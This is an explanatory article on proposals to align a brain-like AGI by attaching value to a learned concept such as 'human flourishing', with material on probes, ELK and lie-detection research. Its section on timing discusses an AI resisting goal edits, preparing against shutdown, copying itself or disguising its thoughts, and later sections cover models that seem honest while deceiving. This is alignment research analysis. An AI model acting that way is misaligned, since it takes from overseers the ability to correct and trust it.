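# Attaching reward directly to a learned concept in a brain-like AGI's world model

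## What are the world model, the value function and the reward in a brain-like AGI?

Attaching reward to a learned concept is a proposed way to give a future artificial intelligence its goals. Engineers would first let the system learn about the world without labels. They would then look inside it for one concept it had formed, such as "human flourishing", and make that concept the system's goal. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It applies to brain-like AGI, which nobody has built. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is software that can work things out and get things done roughly as adult humans can. A brain-like AGI would learn using algorithms similar to those a brain uses within one lifetime.

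The best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries things and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. In model-based RL, the program also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. In *My AGI safety research*, from the end of 2025, Byrnes still counted this plan as one of two "sketchy" routes to alignment that he had in mind. The plan rests on his account of how brains learn and choose. He first published that account as an online series in 2022 and announced a heavy revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026).

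### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they have to learn their job. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than nine tenths of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Byrnes thinks these regions produce useless noise early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth on rules in the genome. For example, it makes a mouse run from a dark shape that expands overhead. It also sends the Learning Subsystem signals, including pleasure and pain, which the Learning Subsystem uses to learn what to pursue.

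Learning from scratch in this sense is compatible with a great deal of innate structure. The genome can fix the wiring plan and the learning rules but not the learned content, so similar learning machinery leaves humans skilled at social deception and squirrels skilled at burying nuts. A contributor to the magazine Asterisk draws this contrast in an essay on Byrnes's theory.

In an AGI of this design, the learning part would be a large trained network and the steering part would be code that people write. That code includes the reward function, which issues the reward signal and which programmers can write however they like. A brain-like AGI therefore need not have human motives, and Byrnes expects that by default its motives would be very alien.

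The learning part mainly produces the world model. The network learns by predicting the next sensory input and comparing its prediction with the input that arrives, so it needs no human teacher. It learns patterns in the input, then patterns among those patterns, until it can represent grass, standing up or being in debt. A concept is a recurring pattern that stands for something. A thought is whatever the world model represents at a given moment. It usually involves many concepts at once and may be a perception, a memory or a plan. The world model also limits what a person can think, so someone looking at an empty desk can't decide to see a cat on it.

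### One decision, step by step

In Byrnes's example, someone is sitting downstairs, feeling cold, and thinks "I'll go and put on my sweater." The value function, a learned component that he places mostly in the striatum, gives this thought a score, which is its value (Byrnes calls it valence). The score is positive because of earlier experience with sweaters. Circuits in the steering part then produce the final verdict. They can override the learned score if they have information of their own, such as a pain signal, and otherwise they pass it through unchanged. A thought with a good verdict persists, leads to further thoughts and drives the muscles, while one with a bad verdict is replaced by another thought.

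So the person gets up and climbs the stairs. For perhaps thirty seconds nothing pleasant happens, and only the learned score keeps the plan going. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits respond to the warmth and the feel of the wool by producing reward.

People mostly consider competing plans one at a time. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and the second thought stays only if it scores higher than the first. Byrnes argues that plans must be considered in turn because a thought occupies much of the cortex, so two full thoughts would interfere. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, where the rats seem to imagine one route and then the other. Longer planning also works by replacing one thought with another. An idle thought about cake gives way to a rough plan for getting some, and then to the idea of phoning the bakery, because each thought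 is closer to actual cake and scores a little higher. Planning for anything with a high value thus draws on everything the world model contains about how to bring it about.

Byrnes thinks the brain holds hundreds or even thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that the value function is one special case. Each predicts a single thing from the current thought, such as whether it will lead to eating or to crying. It is trained by supervised learning, which compares its prediction with a correct answer that arrives soon afterwards. In his example, the neurons that represent kittens shivering in cold rain help a person to recognise and reason about the scene, and through a learned connection they can also bring on tears.

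On this theory, these predictors let the steering part react to concepts it does not itself represent. The Asterisk essayist imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame that follows would come largely from the steering part, which has no representation of "scientist" or "respect". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general problem of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for the "symbol grounding problem". On Byrnes's account, a Thought Assessor makes the connection by learning which patterns in the world model tend to come just before which innate reactions. Engineers could train one for a property they choose, such as "this plan involves being helpful".

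### How reward corrects value

A new value function scores thoughts inaccurately, and the usual way to improve it is temporal-difference learning. Shortly after the value function scores a thought, better evidence arrives, either as a reward or as a higher or lower score for the next thought. The error is the difference between the earlier score and this evidence, and the learning rule moves the earlier score part of the way towards the evidence. Over many repetitions, good scores spread backwards from the reward to the steps that led to it, from the warm sweater to the stairs to the first idea of fetching it. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely matches this error, which is the main reason neuroscientists take the method seriously as a description of brains. The size and direction of each correction also determine whether continued learning would erase a value that engineers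 had set by hand.

Byrnes argues that the value function can learn about distant rewards from few experiences because it takes concepts as its input, and a concept can stay active across many time steps. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so one good lunch can raise the score of everything a person does under that heading. In textbook versions of value learning, by contrast, value moves back only one time step per attempt. If a step lasts a third of a second, a holiday planned a month ahead is millions of steps away, and learning to value the planning would take millions of holidays. The proposal to attach reward directly to a concept depends on the faster kind of learning. If value can attach to a concept after one rewarding experience, an engineer might conceivably be able to attach it without the experience.

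Textbooks usually define value as the expected sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Byrnes thinks the brain's value function is closer to a prediction of the next reward, whenever that comes. He notes that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not leave a memory twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. The two definitions agree in a game with a single reward at the end, and he doubts that the choice between them matters much to the larger picture.

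### Knowing, valuing and receiving reward

Byrnes uses his first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, to distinguish the world model, the value function and the reward, which people conflate in everyday talk. Before tasting the cake, he would have sincerely said that it would be very good. That belief was part of his world model, but his value function gave the thought of the cake only a mild score. When he took a bite, taste signals reached his brainstem and a strong reward followed. The mismatch between the score and the reward corrected his value function, and two years later he was still dropping hints to his family before his birthday. He had also learned something about the taste, but he was making plans because of the new connection between the concept of the cake and its score. That change is a desire update, as opposed to a change in beliefs.

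Each of the three can occur without the others. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but are not moved by the answers. A person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction assigns a low value to something that would bring a high reward. The value determines the choice, so the person never takes the drug and never receives the reward. The 2026 revision adds the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games. If its programmers fixed its reward at zero, it would go on making random moves forever and, Byrnes remarks, would not start fighting for justice.

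An AGI could therefore describe human flourishing flawlessly and still be indifferent to it. The description would be evidence that the AGI's world model contains the concept, but it would not be evidence about the AGI's goals.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

The ordinary approach is to write code that gives reward when the system does what its makers want. If they want it to make money, for example, the code might reward increases in a bank balance. This works while the system is weak, but a more capable one finds that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that no principled line separates unforeseen clever solutions from unforeseen loopholes. A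 search that can find the solutions can also find the loopholes. Penalties have the same weakness, since code can punish only the lies that somebody detects, and a system may learn to avoid detection.

The world model offers a way around the problem. By the time a system can plan well enough to be dangerous, it will probably have learned, from text and from observing people, what people mean by "helping", in far more detail than any programmer could write down. The designers would then need to identify that concept in the world model rather than define it themselves.

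Attaching reward to a learned concept is hard because the world model has no labels. Learning produces an enormous web of connection strengths, in which no programmer has put an entry called "helping humans". Early in training, the concept may not exist yet. Evolution faced the same problem. A gene cannot attach value to "having many descendants", because which neurons come to represent that idea, if any do, depends on the individual's life. Evolution could, however, supply innate rewards for things that simple circuits can detect, such as sweetness and warmth.

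Unlike the genome, engineers can wait until the concept has formed. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* summarises the procedure as activating the relevant representations in the learning part and setting the weights from them to the steering part or the critic (another name for the value function).

Byrnes himself warns against relying on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent. He asks how researchers would handle millions of entries if even one takes careful scrutiny, and whether they would have to stop the system repeatedly as it learns. The plan avoids the first problem because it requires engineers to identify one concept rather than understand the whole model, but continued learning remains a problem.

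### The standing of the theory

This is a hypothesis about brains, extended to a machine that does not exist. Byrnes presents it as what he currently believes, not as settled neuroscience. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is among those sympathetic to his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker oppose it, holding that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and Byrnes expects the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum to side with them. If they are right, the brain is a weaker precedent for the plan. But an AGI would still have the labelling problem, because any network that starts from random weights has to form its own concepts.

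The Asterisk essayist is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". He points to a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there, but it is little evidence for or against Thought Assessors. Research on songbirds is more relevant. When a young bird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how well each note matches a remembered song, so at least one animal's reward signal depends on something the animal has learned.

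In a talk reported in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav, whose lab studies decision-making and cognitive control, suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. If so, the cake story would have to change, because in it a stored concept becomes an explicit goal.

The sharpest dispute concerns language models. Byrnes calls them and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes". He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which makes them fairly good at following instructions in a common-sense way but limits how far they can go beyond what humans already do. In a comment under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he guessed that they would plateau and that other methods would replace them. In the 2026 revision, he estimated that superintelligent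 brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, but said it could arrive sooner or later than that.

Many AI researchers disagree and think that large enough language models may need neither continual learning nor a separate world model. The Asterisk essayist concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's theory would be of little use to AI safety. This disagreement may matter less in practice, because Byrnes allowed in the same comment that his plan could become directly relevant to language models if developers pushed them far enough towards being reinforcement-learning agents. He regarded the training on human feedback then in use as a very small step in that direction.

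## What steps do the proposals prescribe?

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* describes roughly what he would suggest trying if someone published an algorithm for dangerously capable brain-like AGI tomorrow. He was aiming for a future "much better than the world today" and had no plan for reaching the best possible one.

The engineers first train the system as if they cared only about its abilities. Once it has learned enough from human language to have a concept of human flourishing, they look for the pattern of activity that represents the concept, for example by noting which units respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They check the result with interpretability tools. Next they edit the value function to give this pattern an extremely high score. In the bluntest version, they set every other score to zero at the same time. Byrnes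 also suggests a gentler version, in which the old scores fade gradually while the usual learning algorithm gives new ones to whatever helps bring flourishing about.

The engineers are relying on whatever the system has come to associate with the words, and Byrnes expects those associations to be complicated and not very coherent. He admits he can't predict what the system would do next, but he thinks it at least plausible that it would do good things.

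### A person who falls in love with the moon

Byrnes explains the edit by imagining a similar change in a person. Someone hears the person they most admire say that the moon is the best thing there is. The remark affects them a hundred times more than such remarks normally do, perhaps because they are an impressionable teenager or have taken a psychedelic drug, and from then on they love the moon. They look at it more often and might collect moon-themed trading cards. If NASA asks for volunteers to fly there, they may sign up, and if a supervillain plans to blow it up, they will want to stop him. They don't need to be taught each of these behaviours, because thoughts about the cards and the flight now appeal to them by involving the moon.

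People assign value to concepts by themselves, such as the moon, and even argue about which ones deserve it. This is odd, because the moon is neither an action someone can perform nor a state of the world someone can try to bring about. Byrnes thinks the ability to value concepts comes with the brain's learning algorithm and that future AGIs could plausibly have it too.

A clever person who loves the moon would notice that the attachment makes no sense, but Byrnes argues that they wouldn't necessarily drop it. He illustrates this with a conversation in which one person urges another to put pebbles in their ears, and the other keeps asking why. Eventually the answers have to reach something that the listener simply finds good or bad. Someone thinking alone about what to do with their life can likewise judge their conclusions only by the values they already have. If they value the moon highly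 enough compared with friendship, justice, food and everything else, Byrnes expects this to shift their plans and even their philosophy towards the moon, though he can't say exactly where they would end up.

The thought experiment is only a partial analogy for the AGI, because the human who loves the moon still has a lifetime of other values, while the edited AGI would have almost none. Byrnes concedes that the AGI's motivations would be unlike those of any human or animal, so he has no point of reference for guessing what else could go wrong.

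### How a plan gets its score

To show how value spreads from a concept to a plan, Byrnes uses a simplified model in which a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. As a formula:

V(T) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here T is the thought, each v is the value of one concept in it, and each w is the share of attention that concept receives, with the shares adding up to 1. For example, the value of the thought of a moon poster on a wall combines the values of "the moon", "a poster on a wall" and "a white circle on a black background", and depends on which of these the person is attending to.

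Suppose engineers set the value of human flourishing to 10 and leave the value of battery charging at 0. The thought "recharge the battery" scores 0, so a system that considered only this thought would let its battery run out. The thought "recharge the battery to keep promoting human flourishing" contains both concepts. If charging takes 60% of the attention and flourishing 40%, the thought scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the system goes to its charger.

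The simple model can't fully explain how a valued concept produces action, because it assigns a full 10 to thinking only about flourishing and less to any plan for doing something about it.

The formula also gives the wrong answer about the supervillain. A thought about blowing up the moon includes the moon, so the formula makes it attractive. Byrnes proposes that this thought has two steps, one with the moon present and one with it gone, and that the brain responds to the change between them. If the moon contributes 5 to the first step and nothing to the second, the change is −5 and the thought is repellent. He compares this loosely to the differences between successive scores in temporal-difference learning. In 2023 he was still unsure of the details and expected them to be obvious by the time AGI exists. They matter because the same mechanism would have to make the AGI object to a future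 without human flourishing.

### Why other values have to come back

An agent that knew everything could manage with flourishing as its only value, since it could work out each time how an errand served that value. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic for any actual agent, and that the brain stores the results of such reasoning. If keeping a to-do list helps someone achieve a thing they value, the list acquires some value of its own after a couple of repetitions. In the battery example, the value of charging might rise from 0 to 3, and the system would then recharge without thinking about why.

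The old values are left to decay gradually because they include shortcuts that the system learned while pursuing other things. Wiping them all at once could leave it incompetent until it learned new ones. Byrnes adds in the essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025) that the loss of ability depends on how much the system relies on habit rather than explicit planning, which needs no stored shortcuts.

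The returning values are risky because nothing in the code distinguishes a means from an end. An AGI that has come to like gathering resources for the sake of flourishing might, on reflection, decide that it cares more about the resources. Byrnes accepts that this could happen but hopes it won't, because he expects a means to end up with less value than the end it serves. In the textbook definition of value, that gap comes from discounting distant rewards. Without the discount, a step that reliably led to a reward would eventually be valued as highly as the reward itself. Byrnes doubts that brains follow the textbook definition, so his plan would have to ensure the gap by design. By 2025 he was describing a version in which engineers alter the learning algorithm so that no other desire can rival the one they inserted.

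### Three related proposals

Byrnes had published a more elaborate version of the idea in 2022, in the "controlled AGI" part of his online series. That year the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed something similar in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which other researchers usually call by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search". Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, argued in 2024 that such plans form a family, which he named "goals selected from learned knowledge".

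| Proposal | What engineers edit | When they edit it | What the system must already contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2022 | The reward function, which they tie to a trained Thought Assessor | Before deployment, with reward continuing afterwards | A concept that human labels can pick out |
| Byrnes, 2023 | The value function's score for one concept | Once the concept has formed | The concept, and a value function separate from the world model |
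| Wentworth, 2022 | The target of an internal search process | Probably again and again during training | The concept, and a general-purpose search with a changeable target |
| Herd, 2024 | Whichever part of the system holds its goals | During a pause in training, at roughly human-level understanding | A well-formed representation of the goal, and a part that steers by it |

In the 2022 version, the system watches a large number of videos that people label second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says the words "human flourishing". These labels train a Thought Assessor, which should end up connected most strongly to the flourishing concept and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. Once the system is running, the reward function issues reward in proportion to how strongly each thought activates the assessor, and the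 value function learns from that reward as usual. The 2023 plan skips the middle stage and writes the value in directly. This is simpler, but no stream of reward keeps renewing the value after the edit.

In Wentworth's version, engineers find the AI's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach goals, and aim that process at the concept. He assumes that the AI will form concepts much like human ones, because the world's structure favours certain concepts ("natural abstractions"). He also assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search that engineers can aim at a new target.

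Byrnes thinks his plan differs from Wentworth's mainly in what programmers build and what the network has to learn. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he expects beliefs and desires to occupy two separate learned structures because the source code will keep them apart. Engineers would then know where to make the edit, although they would still have to find the concept. Wentworth expects one large structure that contains both implicitly, so his engineers would have to find both the concept and the place that holds the goal. His plan therefore requires more from interpretability, but it could apply to a network that nobody designed to have a value function.

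In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that trained systems would contain such a search. He argued that searching is slow, so a capable system will probably consider only a few plans, or perhaps a million, and most of its skill will lie in how it comes up with them. Giving the search a new target would not change how the system comes up with plans. Wentworth replied that a good search can find its own shortcuts. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He added that people take on new goals all the time, and described someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. Shah granted that a system could work this way but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

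Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts all serve the goal of winning. Its table of solved endgames would be useless if someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead.

Byrnes's plan avoids Shah's first doubt, because a brain-like AGI by definition plans by comparing the scores of thoughts. But the Stockfish example does apply to it, because a value function that has spent years learning what helps with one set of goals would have to relearn much of this for a new set. Neither Byrnes nor Wentworth estimates how long that would take.

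Herd mostly explains what the plans have in common and why that might be an advantage. The usual approach is to reward good behaviour and hope that the right goal forms as a result. He compares this to teaching an alien kindness by showing it examples, from which it might learn something closer to charity. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it was thinking about kindness and tell it "that!" Herd also includes agents built from language models, for which the "edit" is a written instruction stating the goal. The system must already understand the language and be designed to act on the instruction.

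### When to make the edit

The edit has to come after the system understands human flourishing but before the system can resist it. Byrnes puts the later limit at the point where the system is willing and able to undermine its developers' plans, make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts.

An agent with a goal for the future is likely to resist having that goal replaced, because the replacement would usually make the goal less likely to be achieved. Byrnes imagines a man several years into a nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is. The man refuses because, once content, he would not finish the project. Byrnes treats this resistance as a very strong default, but exceptions are possible, since people sometimes welcome changes in what they want, and an AGI might have other desires that lead it to accept the edit.

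The developers' usual way of correcting mistakes stops working at the same point. As Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, they now turn off a misbehaving agent, change something and try again. A good enough planner will foresee this and prepare for it, just as someone who suspects the cafeteria is closed packs a lunch. So if engineers attach value to the wrong concept, they can fix the mistake only while the system is too weak to prepare for their next attempt.

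Byrnes hopes, but does not argue, that understanding will come long before the ability to resist. He suggests confining the system to an isolated environment and perhaps starting its training in a passive mode, in which it predicts but does not act. Passive training would help because a system with few desires has little to defend. But he suspects that the AGI might need a robot body for part of its training to learn that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not. If so, it may have to start acting, and so start forming desires, before its concepts are good enough to use.

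Herd is more confident that developers can stop training at about the right level, because deep networks have so far improved fairly predictably. If the system is still below human ability and confined, developers could probably make several attempts and examine the result each time.

Byrnes's later writing suggests that less time would be available. In *My AGI safety research*, he expects a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from modest to superhuman abilities. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers a future in which training needs little computing power. That would let engineers repeat a failed attempt quickly, but also let rival groups build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two, and quite possibly within months.

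He also doubts there that a system would learn good motives before bad ones. He argues that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, because how someone comes across affects other people's immediate reactions and so matters more to a system learning to predict them. He is discussing motives that arise from human approval, but his argument is partly about concepts, so it could also apply to the 2023 plan. If engineers made the edit early for safety, the system might have a concept of people looking well but not yet one of people being well.

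Wentworth suggests redirecting the search regularly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, so that the system never spends long pursuing the wrong thing. Engineers would have to keep examining the network as it changes. Byrnes warns in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a firm that keeps pausing its AGI for analysis could lose to a less careful competitor that runs its own at full speed.

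### How confident are the authors?

Herd is the most hopeful of the three. In 2023 he argued that plans of this kind have a low "alignment tax", meaning that making a system safe takes little design work or computing power beyond what it takes to make it as capable as possible. He also argued that they suit the kinds of AI that companies are likely to build anyway. He had found no compelling argument that they would fail, though he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%. His argument for a low alignment tax is convincing if engineers edit the system once, during a single pause, but weaker if they have to repeat the edit as the system learns. Herd himself left open whether the initial alignment would last.

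Wentworth presented his version as a baseline that other alignment schemes should beat. He thought it was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

Byrnes has become less confident in his plan. In 2023 he had no strong reason to believe either that it would lead to a good future or that it wouldn't. He was still more optimistic than some, such as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whom he understood to be at least 90% sure that developers would not get anywhere near the goal they intended. Byrnes also thought the plan so obvious that any future developer of brain-like AGI would think of it immediately.

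In August 2025 he wrote that he had become more pessimistic, mainly because the meaning of a concept shifts as a system learns, so a desire attached to it has no stable basis. Four months later, in *My AGI safety research*, he described the plan as having "severe issues" that might have no solution, and complained that it felt like "a hacky mess". His views changed because he thought further about what happens after the edit, not because of any experiment.

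By 2026 he preferred to give an AGI something like human social instincts. He expected that approach to fail, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he called himself "much more pessimistic" about the alternative. He has kept part of the 2023 plan. To build those instincts, engineers would need to know which of the system's concepts stand for human emotions, and he leans towards letting the system form those concepts by watching people and then having engineers find and label them.

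## How can one concept be found in an unlabelled world model?

Engineers can look for a concept by showing the system material that should evoke it, recording which units are active, and subtracting the activity produced by similar material without the concept. They need the subtraction because most of a network's activity at any moment concerns other things. For example, a clip of a wedding activates patterns for faces, music and indoor light. A clip of the same people waiting in the same hall activates most of those patterns too, so subtracting its activity leaves a pattern that has more to do with the celebration. Neuroscientists use a similar idea when they tag the brain cells active during one experience.

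The more closely two inputs match apart from the concept, the less irrelevant activity remains when the network's responses to them are compared. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, for example with a dog in place of a cat.

### The arithmetic of contrast

Suppose engineers record the activity of d units as a list of d numbers, h. They have n₊ examples with the concept and n₋ examples without it. The difference of means is:

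w = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

If three units have an average activity of (5, 2, 7) with the concept and (5, 2, 1) without it, w is (0, 0, 6) and only the third unit matters. In real networks many units usually differ a little, so w describes a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity, rather than a single "flourishing neuron". To measure how strongly a new thought activates the concept, engineers multiply each unit's activity by its entry in w and add up the results:

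s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum, but a training algorithm chooses the weights. The probe turns the sum into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(h) + b))

Here b is an adjustable constant. Each labelled example incurs a penalty of −log p if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent, and training adjusts the weights and b to minimize the average penalty. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, whereas a probe uses whatever best separates them, so it can leave out part of the concept if some other clue separates them better. A Thought Assessor trained on labelled videos would be a probe, though not necessarily a linear one.

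Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied the method on a large scale in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Some of the remaining activity was unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction, or "emotion vector", per emotion.

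Anthropic's "persona vectors" (2025) do the same for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. Researchers can then monitor the trait by measuring activity along the vector, or weaken it by subtracting the vector while the model runs.

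### "Human flourishing" or someone saying "human flourishing"?

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes imagines a questioner asking how engineers would know they had found the concept of flourishing and not "person saying the words 'human flourishing'". He accepts that this identification could go wrong.

Suppose engineers collect 100 clips that show people flourishing, and someone says the phrase in 95 of them. They also collect 100 clips with neither flourishing nor the phrase. A detector that responded only to the phrase would classify 195 of the 200 clips correctly. A detector of flourishing would classify all 200 correctly, but it would be harder to learn, because flourishing may look like a harvest in one clip and a recovery from illness in another, while the phrase sounds much the same every time. A training algorithm could easily settle on the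 phrase and treat the five flourishing clips without it as noise.

The difference of means would contain both the phrase and flourishing. If the network had one pattern for each, with activity 1 when present and 0 when absent, the averages would differ by 0.95 for the phrase and by 1 for flourishing. If engineers gave this mixture a high value, the AGI would like hearing about flourishing almost as much as flourishing itself.

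The engineers need clips in which only one of the two is present, since more clips of the same kind wouldn't help. They could add a clip of a family celebrating a recovery without commentary, and one of an official reading out the phrase in a bombed town.

| What the clip contains | Label | Original clips | Added clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing and the phrase | Positive | 95 | 0 |
| Flourishing without the phrase | Positive | 5 | 95 |
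| The phrase without flourishing | Negative | 0 | 95 |
| Neither | Negative | 100 | 0 |

The phrase now occurs in 95 of 195 positive clips and 95 of 195 negative ones, so it cancels out of the difference of means. A detector of the phrase would classify 195 of the 390 clips correctly, the same as chance.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their emotion vectors. They wrote messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter had just taken her first steps, and the matching vectors became active. They also changed only a number in a message and found that the "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg. In the network's early layers, a statement about feeling an emotion and a statement about not feeling it activated the vector similarly,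 and their effects differed only in later layers. Engineers who looked for the concept of flourishing in layers too close to the input might therefore find little more than a representation of the words.

Hidden clues have also misled researchers who weren't looking for them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal feature of a language model that distinguished AI-written from human-written text fairly well. The feature responded mainly to full stops. In the study's data, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. A simple probe trained on the same data had picked up the same clue. Engineers can balance out the phrase because they have thought of it, but they could miss other clues, such as smiling faces, sunny weather or uplifting music.

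### Flourishing, or what a person would call flourishing?

Even a careful choice of clips would leave one confusion, which comes from the people who label them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), analyses it using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some footage would look good only because someone had tampered with the camera. The model must represent the tampering somehow to predict this footage, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

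People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The "direct translator" puts what the model represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when people can't tell what happened, for example because the tampering is too subtle to notice. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

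In the search for flourishing, the counterpart of the human simulator is a pattern that means "a person watching this would call it flourishing". To separate it from flourishing, engineers would need clips about which they know more than the clip shows, such as one of a cheerful family they later learned had been threatened into smiling. Adding clips that people label just by watching wouldn't help, and the better-informed labels only cover deceptions that somebody has uncovered.

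The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the model's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary a great deal but contain only what a person could have inferred.

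ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so its counterexamples show that a failure is possible rather than likely. Also, unlike a reporter, which can learn to simulate a person from scratch, a difference of means can only pick out patterns that the world model already contains. But a system that has learned a lot about people has probably learned what they approve of, so a difference of means could still pick out that pattern instead of the intended concept.

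Experiments have found a similar ambiguity. When a language model tells the truth, its answer is the same as the correct answer, so a probe trained only on truthful cases could be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on a model trained by reward to play a game in which it sometimes had to deceive. When the model deceived, probes in the middle layers still indicated the correct answer, but the readings in later layers reversed. This result comes from one small, artificial setting.

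### The first-person problem

Contrast is harder to use on concepts that concern the system's own conduct. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive, but if it disliked deception by anyone, he would want its owners to shut it down before it escaped human control and killed everyone. People deceive one another constantly, and an AGI determined to stop them might conclude that it had to control them. Labelled videos of Alice deceiving Bob teach the system to recognise deception by other people. It is difficult to turn such examples into a preference about the system's own behaviour, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem.

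Engineers could instead try to record the system's activity while it is being sincerely helpful. But as Byrnes points out in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, its actions would look the same if it were helping for some hidden purpose. If engineers label its actions anyway, they can't separate "I said something dishonest" from "I got caught saying something dishonest", and they have to let it act before they have reason to trust it. They could also try to find out how the system represents itself and use that to turn the third-person concept into a first-person one. Byrnes notes that people do something like this. For example, someone whose friends all start wearing green lipstick may come to want to wear it too. He doesn't know how the brain does it. Human flourishing largely avoids the problem, which is partly why he used it as his example.

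The emotion experiments offer some encouragement, because the vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues derived from stories about other people influenced what the model said and did when it was replying as Claude. In a follow-up, they generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to the direction for the other speaker's, and the story vectors were closer to the current speaker's. Third-person material can therefore produce patterns that affect a system's own behaviour. However, the model used the same directions whichever character was speaking, and they still appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". These directions represent "whoever is speaking now", not "I", so an AGI that valued honesty in this form might still want to enforce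 it on others.

Research on detecting lies shows how hard it is to obtain first-person examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on pairs of prompts, one telling a model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, both followed by the same statement about the blue whale. The researchers then tested the probes on the model's own responses in ten sets of more realistic deception scenarios. Pretending on request is a doubtful substitute for lying, because the probe might only be detecting the request. *The Truth Was Never Gone* supports this worry with a control experiment. The researchers inserted replies that didn't address the matter in question and so contained no lie, yet probes could still detect whether the model had been instructed to deceive. The same doubt applies to persona vectors if the model shows the trait only because someone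 asked for it.

### How well do the methods work in language models?

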